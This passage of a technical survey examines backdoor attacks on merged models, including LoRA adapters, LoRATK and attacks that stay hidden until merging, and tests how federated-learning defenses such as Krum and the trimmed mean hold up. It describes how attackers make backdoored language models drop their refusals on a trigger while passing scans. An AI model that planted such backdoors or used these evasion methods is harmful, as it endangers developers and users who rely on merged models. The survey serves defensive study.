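Adding a second honest model to the merge almost eliminated the backdoor under task arithmetic and DARE. The coefficient λ stayed at 1, so interference from the added task vector, not a smaller coefficient, weakened the backdoor. The second model gave no such protection under TIES. One plausible reason is that TIES keeps the largest entries of each task vector, and this attacker enlarges the malicious entries.

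Before merging, the adapted model answered about 60% of harmful requests even without the trigger, so a defender who tried a few such requests would have rejected it. After merging, the rate without the trigger was never above 8.3%, and a defender who tested only the merged model would have missed the warning sign. Because Chen and colleagues built this version as a comparison for their own attack, the figures are weak evidence of how well the original attack performs the task it was designed for.

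### Backdoors in small adapters

Training an adapter usually changes the weights much less than training the whole model does, so merging should remove an adapter's backdoor more easily. In *LoBAM*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this on a large image model, ViT-L/14. They trained one malicious contributor's model with the BadMerging attack, either in full or as a LoRA adapter, and merged it with five honest contributors' models. The adapter's rank, r, determines how many values the attacker trains.

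| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, r = 4 | LoRA, r = 8 | LoRA, r = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (%), target in the attacker's own task | 98.6 | 46.8 | 57.3 | 58.6 |
| Distance from base model | 129.4 | 4.2 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Success (%), target in another contributor's task | 98.3 | 30.4 | 35.3 | 41.9 |
| Distance from base model | 171.7 | 3.7 | 6.5 | 9.2 |

The adapters changed the model 16 to 47 times less than full fine-tuning did, but the attack still worked on 30% to 59% of pictures containing the trigger, so defenders can't assume that a small contribution is harmless. Such a small change may be enough because BadMerging exploits a weakness already in the base model.

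LoBAM restores most of the lost strength. The attacker trains a clean adapter and a malicious one, then enlarges only the difference between them. This difference is the backdoor vector that Pawlak and colleagues later studied. On CIFAR100, LoBAM succeeded more than 98% of the time, whether the target class belonged to the attacker's task or to someone else's, while the next best attack reached at most 57%. Enlarging the whole malicious model worked badly. Yin and colleagues limit how far they enlarge the difference, because a model that deviates too much from a clean one is easier to detect.

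All of these tests used image models that the researchers had trained themselves, although they studied LoRA because very large models are costly to train. Researchers have since used LoBAM to test defenses, including the repair method in *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026).

People also subtract task vectors, usually to make a model forget a skill. Subtracting an ordinary malicious task vector would push the weights away from its backdoor, but *BadTV* (2025) describes one whose backdoor works whether the user adds or subtracts the vector. This attack, too, needs only one malicious contributor.

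### Adapters that are already merges

*LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the attacker does the merging, rather than the victim as in the attacks above. The attacker trains an adapter that contains only a backdoor, downloads a popular adapter that improves some skill, merges the two and uploads the result. The backdoor and the skill mostly occupy different types of layer, so they interfere little with each other. The attacker can merge the same backdoor into many other adapters without further training.

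The improved skill gives people a reason to download a stranger's upload, and many shared adapters are available to start from. In May 2025, Liu and colleagues counted between 848 and 1,909 on Hugging Face for each of four popular base models, and at least 92% were LoRA adapters.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, repeated the attack on two small chat models, using a task adapter they had trained themselves instead of a downloaded one. They used 99 harmful requests and two trigger designs. Qwen3-4B refused 98% to 99% of the requests before the attack and 9% to 10% afterward. Its accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions fell from 73.4% to 72.4% or 72.5%, a loss a user would hardly notice.

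The other model, Llama 3.2 3B, answered 95% to 96% of the requests after the attack, but it had refused at most 2% of them beforehand, so this result reveals almost nothing about the attack. The Qwen result is much more informative because it shows that the adapter suppressed the model's refusals. However, the published figures do not include refusals without the trigger after merging, so it is unclear whether the adapter did this only when the trigger was present.

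The same survey tested a defense called Safe LoRA, which compares an adapter with the weight changes between a base model and its safety-trained version, and corrects the layers that deviate most. Safe LoRA lowered LoRATK's success rate by at most 4 points, and left it unchanged in one of the four tests. Li, Liu and colleagues suggest that safety training mainly changes layers other than those that hold the backdoor.

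LoRATK makes it harder for a defender to count contributors. Someone who merges five downloaded adapters may be combining the work of many more than five people, because each adapter may already be a merge. The re-test measured the attacker's combined adapter at full strength, so it does not show how well the backdoor would survive a second merge with a small λ.

### Attacks that need several malicious models

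A defender could have exposed any of the malicious models above by testing it with the right trigger before merging. Researchers have also built models that behave safely on their own and become harmful only after merging.

MergeBackdoor, an early attack presented at USENIX Security 2025, showed that merging several models without working backdoors can produce a model that has one. As Chen and colleagues point out, the attacker has to control all the specialized models in the merge. This could happen if someone publishes a set of models meant to be merged together, but it is much less likely when a defender picks models from unrelated contributors.

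Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, tested an attack called TrojanMerge that needs two malicious contributors. The merged model answers harmful requests in general, without a trigger, so the attack is not strictly a backdoor. For each of three model families, they modified two published chat models and merged them. The table gives the percentage of requests each model answered from AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests.

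| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, original | 3.1 | 1.0 | 25.0 |
| Second model, original | 8.1 | 1.9 | 21.9 |
| Merge of the originals | 1.9 | 3.1 | 24.0 |
| First model, modified | 26.3 | 23.3 | 23.1 |
| Second model, modified | 29.0 | 3.1 | 26.2 |
| Merge of the modified models | 71.9 | 81.0 | 85.4 |

Merging clearly made the modified models more dangerous, but the claim that they look safe before merging is only partly true. Both Llama 2 models and one of the Llama 3 models answered 23% to 29% of harmful requests after the modification, up from between 1% and 8%. All six models also scored 5 to 16 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The Mistral models, which showed the smallest change in safety, had the largest drop in MMLU scores. A defender who compared any of these models with its original would have found something wrong, although an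 attacker could present a modified model as a new one with no original for comparison.

The attack's success also depends on how the defender merges the models. Average rates were between 74% and 79% for four merging methods, but for any setting not fixed in advance, Li, Zhang and colleagues chose the value that produced the most harmful answers. The attack had little effect when they multiplied the combined task vector by 0.4 or less, which is λ = 0.2 or less for each contributor if the two have equal weight. It was also weaker when one model dominated. For Mistral, the merged model answered 84.8% of harmful requests with a 60–40 split and 46.9% with a 90–10 split.

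Li, Zhang and colleagues then tried a merging method that uses examples of safe behavior to choose the coefficients. It gave nearly all the weight to one of the two models. They count this as a failure of the defense because the result is no longer a real merge. It may still be a good outcome for a defender, since the harm comes from combining the two models, but they do not report how many harmful requests the resulting model answered. None of their merges included an honest contributor, so the effect of adding one is also unknown.

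### One malicious model that is safe on its own

Chen and colleagues showed that a single malicious contributor can backdoor a merged model. In their scenario, the attacker uploads a model that specializes in refusing harmful requests. The hosting site scans it for backdoors and finds none, and a developer then merges it with other models to make the result safer. The attacker does not know which other models or merging method the developer will use.

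They tested this on three base models with 120 harmful requests not used in training. On its own, the malicious model refused every request, with or without the trigger. The table gives success rates in percent with the trigger present, after merging the malicious model with one or two honest models at λ = 1.

| Base model | Honest models in the merge | Task arithmetic | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
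| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 90.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 94.2 | 93.3 | 94.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1 | 86.7 | 85.8 | 87.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 89.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 1 | 95.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 2 | 95.0 | 93.3 | 95.0 |

These rates count every response without a refusal phrase. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge whether the answers to triggered requests were harmful, the rates were lower, between 72% and 86%.

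The Qwen tests are the most realistic because they used honest models that other people had published on Hugging Face, including a programming model called OmniCoder-9B. For Llama and Gemma, the honest models came from a research benchmark. The researchers made the malicious model in every test, so none of these results shows that anyone has used the attack in practice.

Without the trigger, the merged Llama models answered 8% to 18% of harmful requests, compared with 2.5% for merges that used the unmodified base model instead of the malicious one. This higher rate was a slight warning sign, but a defender could not rely on it because the merged Qwen models answered no harmful requests without the trigger.

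The malicious model can even look useful in ordinary safety tests. Chen and colleagues merged a programming model and a multilingual model based on Llama, and the result scored 73.8% on a safety benchmark. Adding the malicious model raised that score to 83.3% but lowered the programming score from 78.3% to 71.6%, a loss a developer might accept for better safety. The benchmark does not contain the trigger, so it measures only the behavior the attacker wants people to see.

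### Inspection before and after merging

Chen and colleagues also tested two detectors that look for signs of a trigger in a model's responses. They used AUROC, which is 50% for random guessing and 100% for perfect separation, to measure how well the first detector, BEAT, distinguished harmful requests with the trigger from harmful requests without it. BEAT scored 50% to 57% on the malicious models alone and 94% to 100% on the merged ones. The second detector, ConfGuard, found nothing in the malicious models but caught most triggered requests after merging.

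A clean scan of each contribution therefore does not show that the merged model is safe, and Chen and colleagues recommend scanning the merged model as well. But the detectors in these tests received requests that contained the trigger, and a defender who does not know the trigger cannot run the same test before release. These detectors are more useful for monitoring requests once the model is in use, when an attacker may send the trigger.

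Another of their experiments suggests a possible check before merging. They compressed the malicious Llama model to 8-bit numbers, a common way to save memory. The compressed model answered 91.7% of harmful requests with the trigger and 72.5% without it, although the full-precision version had refused them all. A defender could check for this loss of refusals without knowing the trigger, but the evidence comes from one model, and Chen and colleagues did not report the same test on a benign model. Brief further training on 1,000 ordinary examples did not expose the backdoor.

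### How many models it takes to weaken the attack

Plain averaging removed most ordinary backdoors in experiments by Arora and colleagues. Chen and colleagues tested whether it would also stop theirs, averaging the malicious model with increasing numbers of honest ones. None of the merged models answered harmful requests without the trigger.

| Models in the average | λ for each model | Success with the trigger (%) |
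|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 91.7 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 87.5 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 16.7 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0 |

Averaging two or three models gave almost no protection, but with four the attack mostly failed. Averaging more models gives each one a smaller coefficient (λ), and this seems to matter more than the number of models. Under task arithmetic at λ = 1, the attack's success rate was still 95% with five models, only one of them backdoored. In a two-model merge, reducing λ to 0.4 only lowered it to 91.7%. The sharp drop came between λ = 0.33 and λ = 0.25.

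Adding still more models at λ = 1 also led the merged model to answer harmful requests without the trigger, 24% of them with six models and 92.5% with seven. Chen and colleagues suspect that the task vectors interfered with one another, and that the large coefficient contributed. They did not report the same merges without the malicious model, so it is unclear how much of this damage the attacker caused.

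A defender can therefore weaken this attack by averaging at least four models, but this also dilutes the skills that honest contributors added. The defense may not work for long, because Chen and colleagues did not design the attack for small coefficients and expect that an attacker could strengthen it. Small coefficients also stopped ordinary backdoors in merged image models, but Zhang and colleagues then designed BadMerging to survive them.

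## How merging differs from federated learning

A small coefficient also weakens backdoors in federated learning, but researchers showed in 2018 that a malicious client can overcome this by sending a larger update. A contributor to a merged model rarely needs to do so. Federated learning defenses depend on assumptions about who contributes, how often and with what data, and some of those assumptions fail for merged models.

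### Model replacement

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, first tried a malicious client that trains its local model on backdoored examples. Averaging canceled most of the client's contribution, and the backdoor soon disappeared from the shared model. Their alternative, model replacement, scales up the client's update so that the backdoor survives averaging.

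Suppose ten clients take part in a round, each with a share of 1/10. One of the model's weights is currently 2.0, and the attacker wants it to be 2.5. If the attacker sends 2.5 and the nine honest changes cancel out, the weight moves by 0.5/10, to 2.05. The attacker therefore multiplies the change by ten and sends 2.0 + 10 × 0.5 = 7.0. The weight now moves by 5.0/10, to exactly 2.5. Doing the same for every weight replaces the shared model with the attacker's. For m clients with equal shares, the attacker sends

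w_sent = w_t + m(X − w_t)

where w_t is the current shared model and X is the malicious one. The factor is larger if the server moves only part of the way toward the clients' average. In the image experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the server moved a tenth of the way, so the factor was 100.

This is close to the attack in Blanchard and colleagues' proof, which required knowing the sum of the honest contributions. Late in training, the attacker doesn't need to know this sum, because the honest clients' remaining changes mostly reflect quirks of their own data and nearly cancel out.

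With model replacement, one malicious client in a single round raised the attack success rate to almost 100%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. The trigger was a natural feature, such as a racing stripe on a car, which made the model label the car a bird. An attacker who controlled 1% of the clients did as well as one who only poisoned the training data of 20%. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic in deployed systems, because it assumes a stronger attacker.

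A contributor to a merge starts with a larger share than a client in federated learning. Task arithmetic usually uses a λ of 0.3, so an attacker in a merge of ten would have to scale a malicious task vector by 3.3 to restore it to full strength, compared with 10 under equal averaging. BadMerging works without this scaling because its trigger is effective at every λ from 0 to 1.

Enlarging the whole task vector would also be risky for the attacker, because people try out a model before they merge it, and one with all its changes multiplied by ten would probably perform terribly. Attackers in federated learning don't face this risk, because nobody runs a client's update as a standalone model. LoBAM avoids the problem by enlarging only the malicious part. A merging attacker can therefore often evade a defender who searches for oversized task vectors.

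### One round instead of many

Merging amounts to a single round of federated averaging. *Task Arithmetic Through The Lens Of One-Shot Federated Learning* (Tao, Mason and colleagues, 2024) shows that task arithmetic is exactly equivalent to one round in which the server multiplies the average update by β = λT, where λ is task arithmetic's scaling coefficient and T is the number of models. With ten models and λ = 0.3, β is 3.

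Stopping after one round increases error even without an attacker. In the theory that Tao and colleagues adapt, which assumes a simpler (convex) training problem, one part of the error grows with the square of the distance between the starting model and the best shared model. Federated averaging divides this part by the number of rounds, so a merge, which has only one round, does not reduce it.

Merging's lack of repeated training rounds matters more for backdoors. After a federated attacker leaves, honest clients keep training the shared model and may erase part of the backdoor when they change the weights that carry it. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Neurotoxin*, using a model that predicts the next word in Reddit posts. The success rate of an ordinary backdoor fell below 50% after 11 rounds and reached zero after 24. Their own attack, which avoids the weights that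 honest clients change most, kept its success rate above 50% for 67 rounds.

How long a backdoor lasts depends partly on when the attacker inserts it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors inserted in very early rounds, when honest updates were large, soon disappeared from the shared model, but those inserted late lasted a long time. Backdoors with unusual triggers also lasted longer, because honest clients had little data that would overwrite them.

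Backdoors from newer attacks fade less during honest rounds. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Threats*, compared success rates 120 rounds after the attack and found that their attack's rate was more than 50% above the baseline's on traffic signs. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) removed the malicious clients after 400 rounds. The success rates of BadNets and Neurotoxin then declined gradually, while that of the paper's own attack, EDBA, remained high. Honest rounds therefore don't reliably remove backdoors, but they are a normal part of federated training. Merging has no such rounds, so a backdoor that would have disappeared within 24 of them stays in the merged model unless someone trains it further.

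A defender's mistakes also do more harm in merging because there is only one round. If a federated server wrongly rejects an honest client, that client or a similar one can contribute later, but if a defender wrongly rejects the only traffic-sign model in a merge, the merged model loses most of what it would have learned about traffic signs.

An attacker who targets a merge also cannot adjust the backdoor from round to round, as they could in federated learning. They have to get it right before uploading the model, although the same upload can then be used in any number of merges.

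### What the attacker can see

A federated client that takes part in two consecutive rounds can subtract the first shared model from the second to get the combined update. Neurotoxin uses this update to predict which weights honest clients will change. The attacker may also know the aggregation rule, because a service provider might publish it to earn trust, as Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. They treat an attacker who also knows every honest client's data and model as a worst case, useful mainly for estimating the possible damage.

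A contributor to a merge usually sees only the base model, but this limited access barely hinders the BadMerging attack. Zhang and colleagues found that giving the attacker the honest contributors' task vectors raised the success rate only from 96.28% to 97.93%, even when the target class belonged to another contributor's task.

The base model also never changes in merging, while a federated attacker has to work against a global model that keeps changing. *Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) notes that federated attackers face random client selection and uncertainty about how the server combines updates. An attacker preparing a model for merging can take months, download popular models that share the same base, and test the merge with every common method.

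### What honest contributors have in common

Federated clients all train for the same task and start each round from the same model. In the experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an honest client made only two passes through its data before sending an update. Honest updates still vary widely because people's photos and messages differ, and learning from these differences is a main purpose of federated learning. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that a server therefore has to accept unusual updates, and an attacker can hide among them.

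Honest contributors to a merge vary more than those in federated learning. Each supplies a complete fine-tuned model and chooses their own learning rate (the size of each training step) and training length. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP for eight tasks and chose the settings that worked best for each. Merging all eight models kept 67.3% of the separate models' accuracy, compared with 77.3% when all eight were trained with the same settings. Uniform settings gave the better result in 92% of the 247 possible merges of two or more of these models.

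Their analysis also shows that a contributor's effective weight in the merge is proportional to the sum of its learning rates over all its training steps. Suppose nine contributors train for the same number of steps and a tenth trains for three times as many at the same learning rate. In a plain average each model has λ = 1/10, but the tenth has an effective weight of 3/12, or 25%. A defender can't treat a long task vector as proof of an attack, since an honest contributor may have trained for longer.

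When a merge combines models trained for different tasks, the contributors don't share a goal, so the honest ones don't form a recognizable group. For example, the only model trained on satellite images is an outlier simply because no other model has that skill.

The defense in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) requires each class the model recognizes to appear in at least one honest client's data, so that some honest training opposes the attacker's. This requirement can fail in a different-task merge, where the attacker may be the only contributor who trained on the attacked task. A same-task merge meets the requirement, so it is more similar to federated learning.

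### Honest majorities and multiple uploads

Robust aggregation rules come with guarantees only if the number of Byzantine contributors stays below a limit. Fang and colleagues assume that attackers control less than half of the clients, because with more it would be easy to manipulate the result. Several rules have stricter limits. From the conditions that Fang and colleagues list, one can work out how many models each rule needs in total:

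| Rule | To tolerate one attacker | To tolerate two attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 3 | 5 |
| Krum | 5 | 7 |
| Bulyan (Krum followed by a trimmed mean) | 7 | 11 |

Many merges combine fewer than seven models. Some federated learning defenses also require the defender to assume a maximum number of attackers in advance, without knowing whether there are any.

A federated system with many clients is less likely to be dominated by malicious contributors than a merge of a few models. Suppose 20% of the available contributors are malicious and the defender picks at random. With 100 clients in a round, the chance that at least half are malicious is less than one in a billion. With five models, the chance of a malicious majority is about 6%, and the chance of at least one malicious model is 67%. In practice, defenders don't choose at random, and an attacker can raise the chance of being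 chosen by advertising an especially accurate model.

Researchers disagree about what share of federated learning clients could realistically be malicious. Herath and colleagues assume that 10% to 20% of clients collude. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), which studies attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy, argues that the literature assumes percentages of compromised clients that are unrealistic in real deployments. Merging leaves less room for this dispute because one malicious model in a merge of five is already 20% of the contributors.

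One person can also pose as many contributors, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) compares the cost of creating fake clients with the cost of taking over real devices. In a system with about 3,400 clients, controlling 5% of them costs $179 with fake clients and $17,000 with compromised ones. Fake clients cost about a dollar each, and an attacker would need about 3,400 of them to outnumber the honest clients. In a merge of five models, an attacker needs only three uploads for a majority, if the defender picks all three.

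Anyone who can open several accounts on a public model site can upload models under different names. The 2018 paper on Sybils assumes that an attacker can get past account checks, and its defense looks for contributions that are too similar. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) instead admits only participants with a credential from a trusted issuer, but it assumes that the issuer is honest and that nobody steals the issuer's signing key.

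The defender of a merge can apply a simpler version of that idea by choosing whose models to use. Companies that pool models for a joint project know one another, so one participant posing as several is less of a concern, though one of the companies may still be malicious. With public downloads, five account names are weak evidence of five independent contributors. LoRATK showed that even one adapter may already contain work by several people.

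### Time to inspect each model

Merging gives the defender one clear advantage, which is that they can inspect each model individually. Many federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any single update. This protects people's data, because an update can reveal what a client trained on, but it also prevents the server from finding a suspicious update or tracing it to a client, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues stress. Any rule that compares individual updates, including Krum and the median, needs a new protocol to work with secure aggregation. Researchers are still working on aggregation that is both private and robust, for example in *PRoVeFL* (2026).

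In federated learning, the server may also be dishonest. It might drop honest updates or give some clients extra weight. Someone who merges models on their own computer doesn't have this problem.

The defender of a merge has every contributed model on disk and no deadline for a next round. They can measure each model's task vector, compare it with the others, run the model on test inputs, and repeat the merge without that model. Eight models can be combined in only 247 ways when each merge uses two or more, few enough that Tao and colleagues made every merge.

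Being able to inspect a model before merging doesn't guarantee that you'll detect an attack. The malicious model that Chen and colleagues built refused every harmful request until they merged it, and the person inspecting a model doesn't know the attacker's trigger. But a federated server using secure aggregation can't run most of these checks on individual clients at all.

### Decentralized adapter training

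Some organizations want to train a language model together without pooling their data or trusting a central server. In decentralized training, each participant, or node, trains its own adapter, sends it to a few neighbors, averages the adapters it receives with its own, and repeats. The process takes many rounds, as in federated learning, but each average combines only a few adapters, as in a merge.

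In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor attack with 16 nodes, one of them malicious. The backdoor made the model refuse any request that contained the trigger. For the first twelve rounds, honest nodes behaved almost as they would have without an attack. The attack's success rate then climbed steeply, reaching 78% at the worst-affected honest node by the last round, compared with a refusal rate of 5% without an attacker. Across four combinations of model and dataset, the average success rate among the attacker's neighbors ranged from 48% to 63%.

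More rounds made this backdoor stronger because the attacker took part in every round. Honest nodes also spread it by averaging part of it into their own adapters and sending the results to their neighbors, so it could reach nodes with no direct link to the attacker. Further training rounds help a defender only if most of the updates they add are free of the backdoor.

A node can also partly inspect the adapters it receives. It can run each one and test its responses, as someone merging downloaded models can, but it sees only its neighbors' adapters and has to judge them in every round. It can use its own adapter as a trusted reference, which someone merging only strangers' models can't do. Biswas and colleagues base their defense, CHORUS, on that reference and on votes among neighbors, and they assume an honest majority in every neighborhood. With few neighbors, that assumption can fail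 as easily as it can in a small merge.

### Assumptions behind each family of defenses

The table compares what the main families of defenses need with what the two kinds of merge provide.

| Defense | What it needs | Same-task merge | Different-task merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum, trimmed mean, median | Honest task vectors that resemble one another, and a limited number of attackers | Moderate resemblance; no guaranteed majority among public uploads | Almost no resemblance; no guaranteed majority |
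| Norm clipping | Honest task vectors of similar length, and an attacker who needs a longer one | Similar lengths if training settings match; some attacks need no extra length | Lengths vary with task and settings; some attacks need no extra length |
| Clustering and similarity checks | Malicious models that resemble one another or stand apart from an honest group | Possible, though a single careful attacker may blend in | Mostly unmet, because honest models also stand apart |
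| Trust scores | Clean data or a trusted model for comparison | Needed for one task | Needed for every task |
| Behavior tests | Access to each model, and inputs that reveal the backdoor | Access yes; trigger unknown | Access yes; trigger unknown, and the target may belong to any task |
| Further honest training | Trusted data, and time to train after combining | Not part of merging; the defender must supply data for one task | Not part of merging; the defender must supply data for every task |

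## Krum, trimmed mean and median applied to task vectors

The best-known federated learning defenses replace the average with a robust aggregation rule. These rules suit merging in that they need only the weights, not data, further training or a guess about the trigger. But they work by finding a group of similar contributions and limiting the influence of anything outside it, and task vectors for different tasks hardly form a group.

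Nobody seems to have published a test of these rules against a backdoor designed for merging. *RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it tested a different federated defense, norm clipping, on merged language models. Any judgment about how the rules would work on merged models is therefore an inference from theorems, federated learning experiments and measured similarities between task vectors.

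### Five rules

Suppose n contributors supply task vectors x_1 to x_n, and the defender assumes that at most f of them are malicious.

| Rule | Merged task vector |
|---|---|
| Krum | The one contributed vector with the lowest score |
| Multi-Krum | The average of the m vectors with the lowest scores, often with m = n − f |
| Trimmed mean | For each weight, drop the f largest and f smallest values and average the rest |
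| Median | For each weight, the middle value, or the average of the middle two if n is even |
| Geometric median | The point with the smallest total distance to all n vectors |

A vector's Krum score is the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbors:

score(i) = Σ ‖x_i − x_j‖², summed over the n − f − 2 vectors x_j closest to x_i

A low score means a vector has many close neighbors. Fang and colleagues state the original rule's condition as n > 2f + 2. A later version counts one more neighbor and requires only n > 2f, which is also the condition for the other rules.

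The geometric median minimizes the sum of distances to the vectors, whereas the ordinary mean minimizes the sum of squared distances. Each vector can be pictured as pulling the median toward itself with a force of one, however far away it is, and the median lies where the pulls cancel. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) proves that P malicious vectors can move the median to any point where the honest pulls add up to a force of P or less. This region is larger when the honest vectors are more spread out.

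All five rules give the same merged model whether the defender applies them to task vectors or to whole models, because the base weights cancel out in every comparison. Task arithmetic adds nλ times the average task vector to the base model, so the defender would replace that average with the rule's output. For six models at λ = 0.3, nλ is 1.8. Scaling by nλ makes little sense for Krum, which returns a single contributor's vector, so the natural choice there is to add that vector at λ = 1.

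### What the guarantee promises

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a common measure for comparing robust rules. They call a rule F (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and any group S of n − f of them,

‖F(x_1, …, x_n) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) Σ ‖x_i − x̄_S‖²

where x̄_S is the average of the group and the sum runs over its members. The left side is the squared error, meaning how far the rule's output is from the group's average. The right side is κ times the group's own variation. The defender doesn't know which contributors are honest, so the inequality has to hold for every possible group of that size, including the honest one.

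The guarantee requires zero error when the honest vectors are identical and allows a large error when they vary a lot. Simple averaging has no finite κ, because one attacker can move the average anywhere.

*Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) slightly improves the bound for Krum and proves the first one for Multi-Krum, which it says practitioners prefer. The table combines these results with those of Allouah and colleagues, where r = f/(n − 2f). The last two columns give κ when one contributor is malicious.

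| Rule | Bound on κ | 10 models | 6 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6r(1 + r) | 0.84 | 1.88 |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f | (√(n − 2f) + √(2f) + f/√(n − f))² / (n − 2f) | 2.62 | 3.73 |
| Median and geometric median | 4(1 + r)² | 5.06 | 6.25 |
| Krum | (√2 + 1)²(1 + r) | 6.56 | 7.29 |
| Lowest possible for any rule | r | 0.13 | 0.25 |

The 2023 bound for Krum was 6(1 + r), so the improvement is only about 3%. These are upper bounds, and the true values may be lower. Bareilles and colleagues show that the true value for Krum with ten models is at least 0.8, which is far below the upper bound of 6.56.

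### Krum keeps one skill

For two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c, the squared distance is 2 − 2c. In the BadMerging experiments, Zhang and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.042 between task vectors for different tasks, so the squared distance between two such vectors is about 1.92. In a merge of six models with f = 1, each Krum score is the sum of three of these distances, about 5.75, so all six contributors tie.

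Real task vectors differ in length, which would break the tie. If one vector has length 0.8 and the other five have length 1, the shorter vector scores 4.72 and the others 5.40, so Krum picks the shorter one. In a different-task merge, Krum therefore tends to select the model that changed least from the base, whoever supplied it.

The gap can be much larger than in this example. In the adapter tests by Yin and colleagues, full fine-tuning moved the malicious model about 129 units from the base model, while an adapter moved it only 4 to 8. If someone merged such an adapter with honest models that had moved about 129 units, its squared distance to each honest model would be about half the squared distance between any two of them, so Krum would select the malicious adapter.

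Whichever model Krum selects, the merged model gets that contributor's skill and none of the other five contributors' skills. If the selected model is malicious, the merged model also keeps its backdoor at full strength, without the dilution that stops most ordinary backdoors. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made the same objection in federated learning, where an attacker who gets Krum to choose the backdoored model replaces the shared model without scaling up their update.

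Multi-Krum does less damage than Krum. With six models and m = 5, it drops the vector with the highest score and averages the rest. When the vectors are nearly at right angles, the longest one usually has the highest score, and it may come from an honest contributor who trained for longer. The defender would then lose that contributor's skill and keep the backdoor, whose coefficient would rise from 1/6 to 1/5.

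Krum makes more sense in a same-task merge. Pawlak and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.56 between models fine-tuned on CIFAR100, which gives a squared distance of 0.88. If a malicious model lay farther from the others than they lie from one another, it would get a high score and Krum would not select it. Every honest model has the same skill, so the defender doesn't lose a task by keeping only one. But the defender does give up the extra accuracy that merging was supposed to provide, because the result is just one of the downloaded models.

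### Trimming removes whatever only one contributor has

The trimmed mean and the median treat each weight separately. The table shows one weight in two merges of six models, with f = 1. The 0.90 in the different-task merge comes from an honest contributor, the only one who trained on satellite images, while the 0.90 in the same-task merge comes from an attacker.

| | Different-task merge | Same-task merge |
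|---|---|---|
| The six changes to the weight | 0.9, 0.02, −0.01, 0.03, 0, −0.02 | 0.20, 0.22, 0.19, 0.21, 0.18, 0.90 |
| Mean | 0.153 | 0.317 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.01 | 0.205 |
| Median | 0.01 | 0.205 |

In the same-task merge, both rules work as intended. Their output is 0.205 despite the attacker, close to the 0.20 average of the five honest changes. In the different-task merge, both rules reduce the honest contributor's change from 0.153 to 0.01. If this happens at most of the weights that matter for satellite images, the merged model will classify those images little better than the base model does.

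The extent to which trimming erases a skill depends on whether the skill comes from a few large weight changes or many small ones. Yadav and colleagues found that fine-tuned models performed about as well with only the largest fifth of their changes, which suggests that the large changes matter most. Pawlak and colleagues measured how concentrated task vectors are, on a scale from 0 (all entries equally large) to 1 (only one entry differs from zero). Their task vectors scored 0.32 to 0.33, which is more concentrated than normally distributed random numbers (about 0.20) but far from the extreme in the table. Trimming would probably damage the skills in a different-task merge without removing them completely.

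Trimming would also remove large changes that only an attacker made. It might therefore stop an injected backdoor when the merged models were trained on different tasks, but it would also remove skills that honest contributors added. It is a poor defense against BadMerging, whose inherent trigger depends much less on the malicious weights. A rule that discards what only one contributor learned could also discard an honest contributor's repair of the weakness in the base model, much as TIES and RegMean lost part of that repair.

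In a same-task merge, an attacker can avoid trimming by staying within the range of the honest values. If the attacker's change in the table were 0.215 instead of 0.90, the trimmed mean would keep it. The effect on this weight would be tiny, but a backdoor can consist of small changes to millions of weights.

### How much error the guarantee allows in a merge

A bound on the error means little until one compares it with the size of the thing the defender wants to keep, which is the average of the honest task vectors. For h honest vectors of length 1 with similarity c, the squared length of their average is

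(1 + (h − 1)c) / h

and their variation, the quantity that κ multiplies, is 1 minus this number. With nine honest contributors to a same-task merge (c = 0.56), the squared length is 0.61 and the variation is 0.39. With five honest contributors to a different-task merge (c = 0.042), the squared length is only 0.23 and the variation is 0.77.

The next table shows the largest squared error each guarantee allows, divided by the squared length of the honest average. Every column has one malicious contributor.

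| Rule | Same task, 10 models | Same task, 6 models | Different tasks, 10 models | Different tasks, 6 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.54 | 1.02 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.7 | 2.0 | 15 | 12 |
| Median and geometric median | 3.3 | 3.4 | 29 | 21 |
| Krum | 4.2 | 4.0 | 38 | 24 |
| Lowest possible for any rule | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

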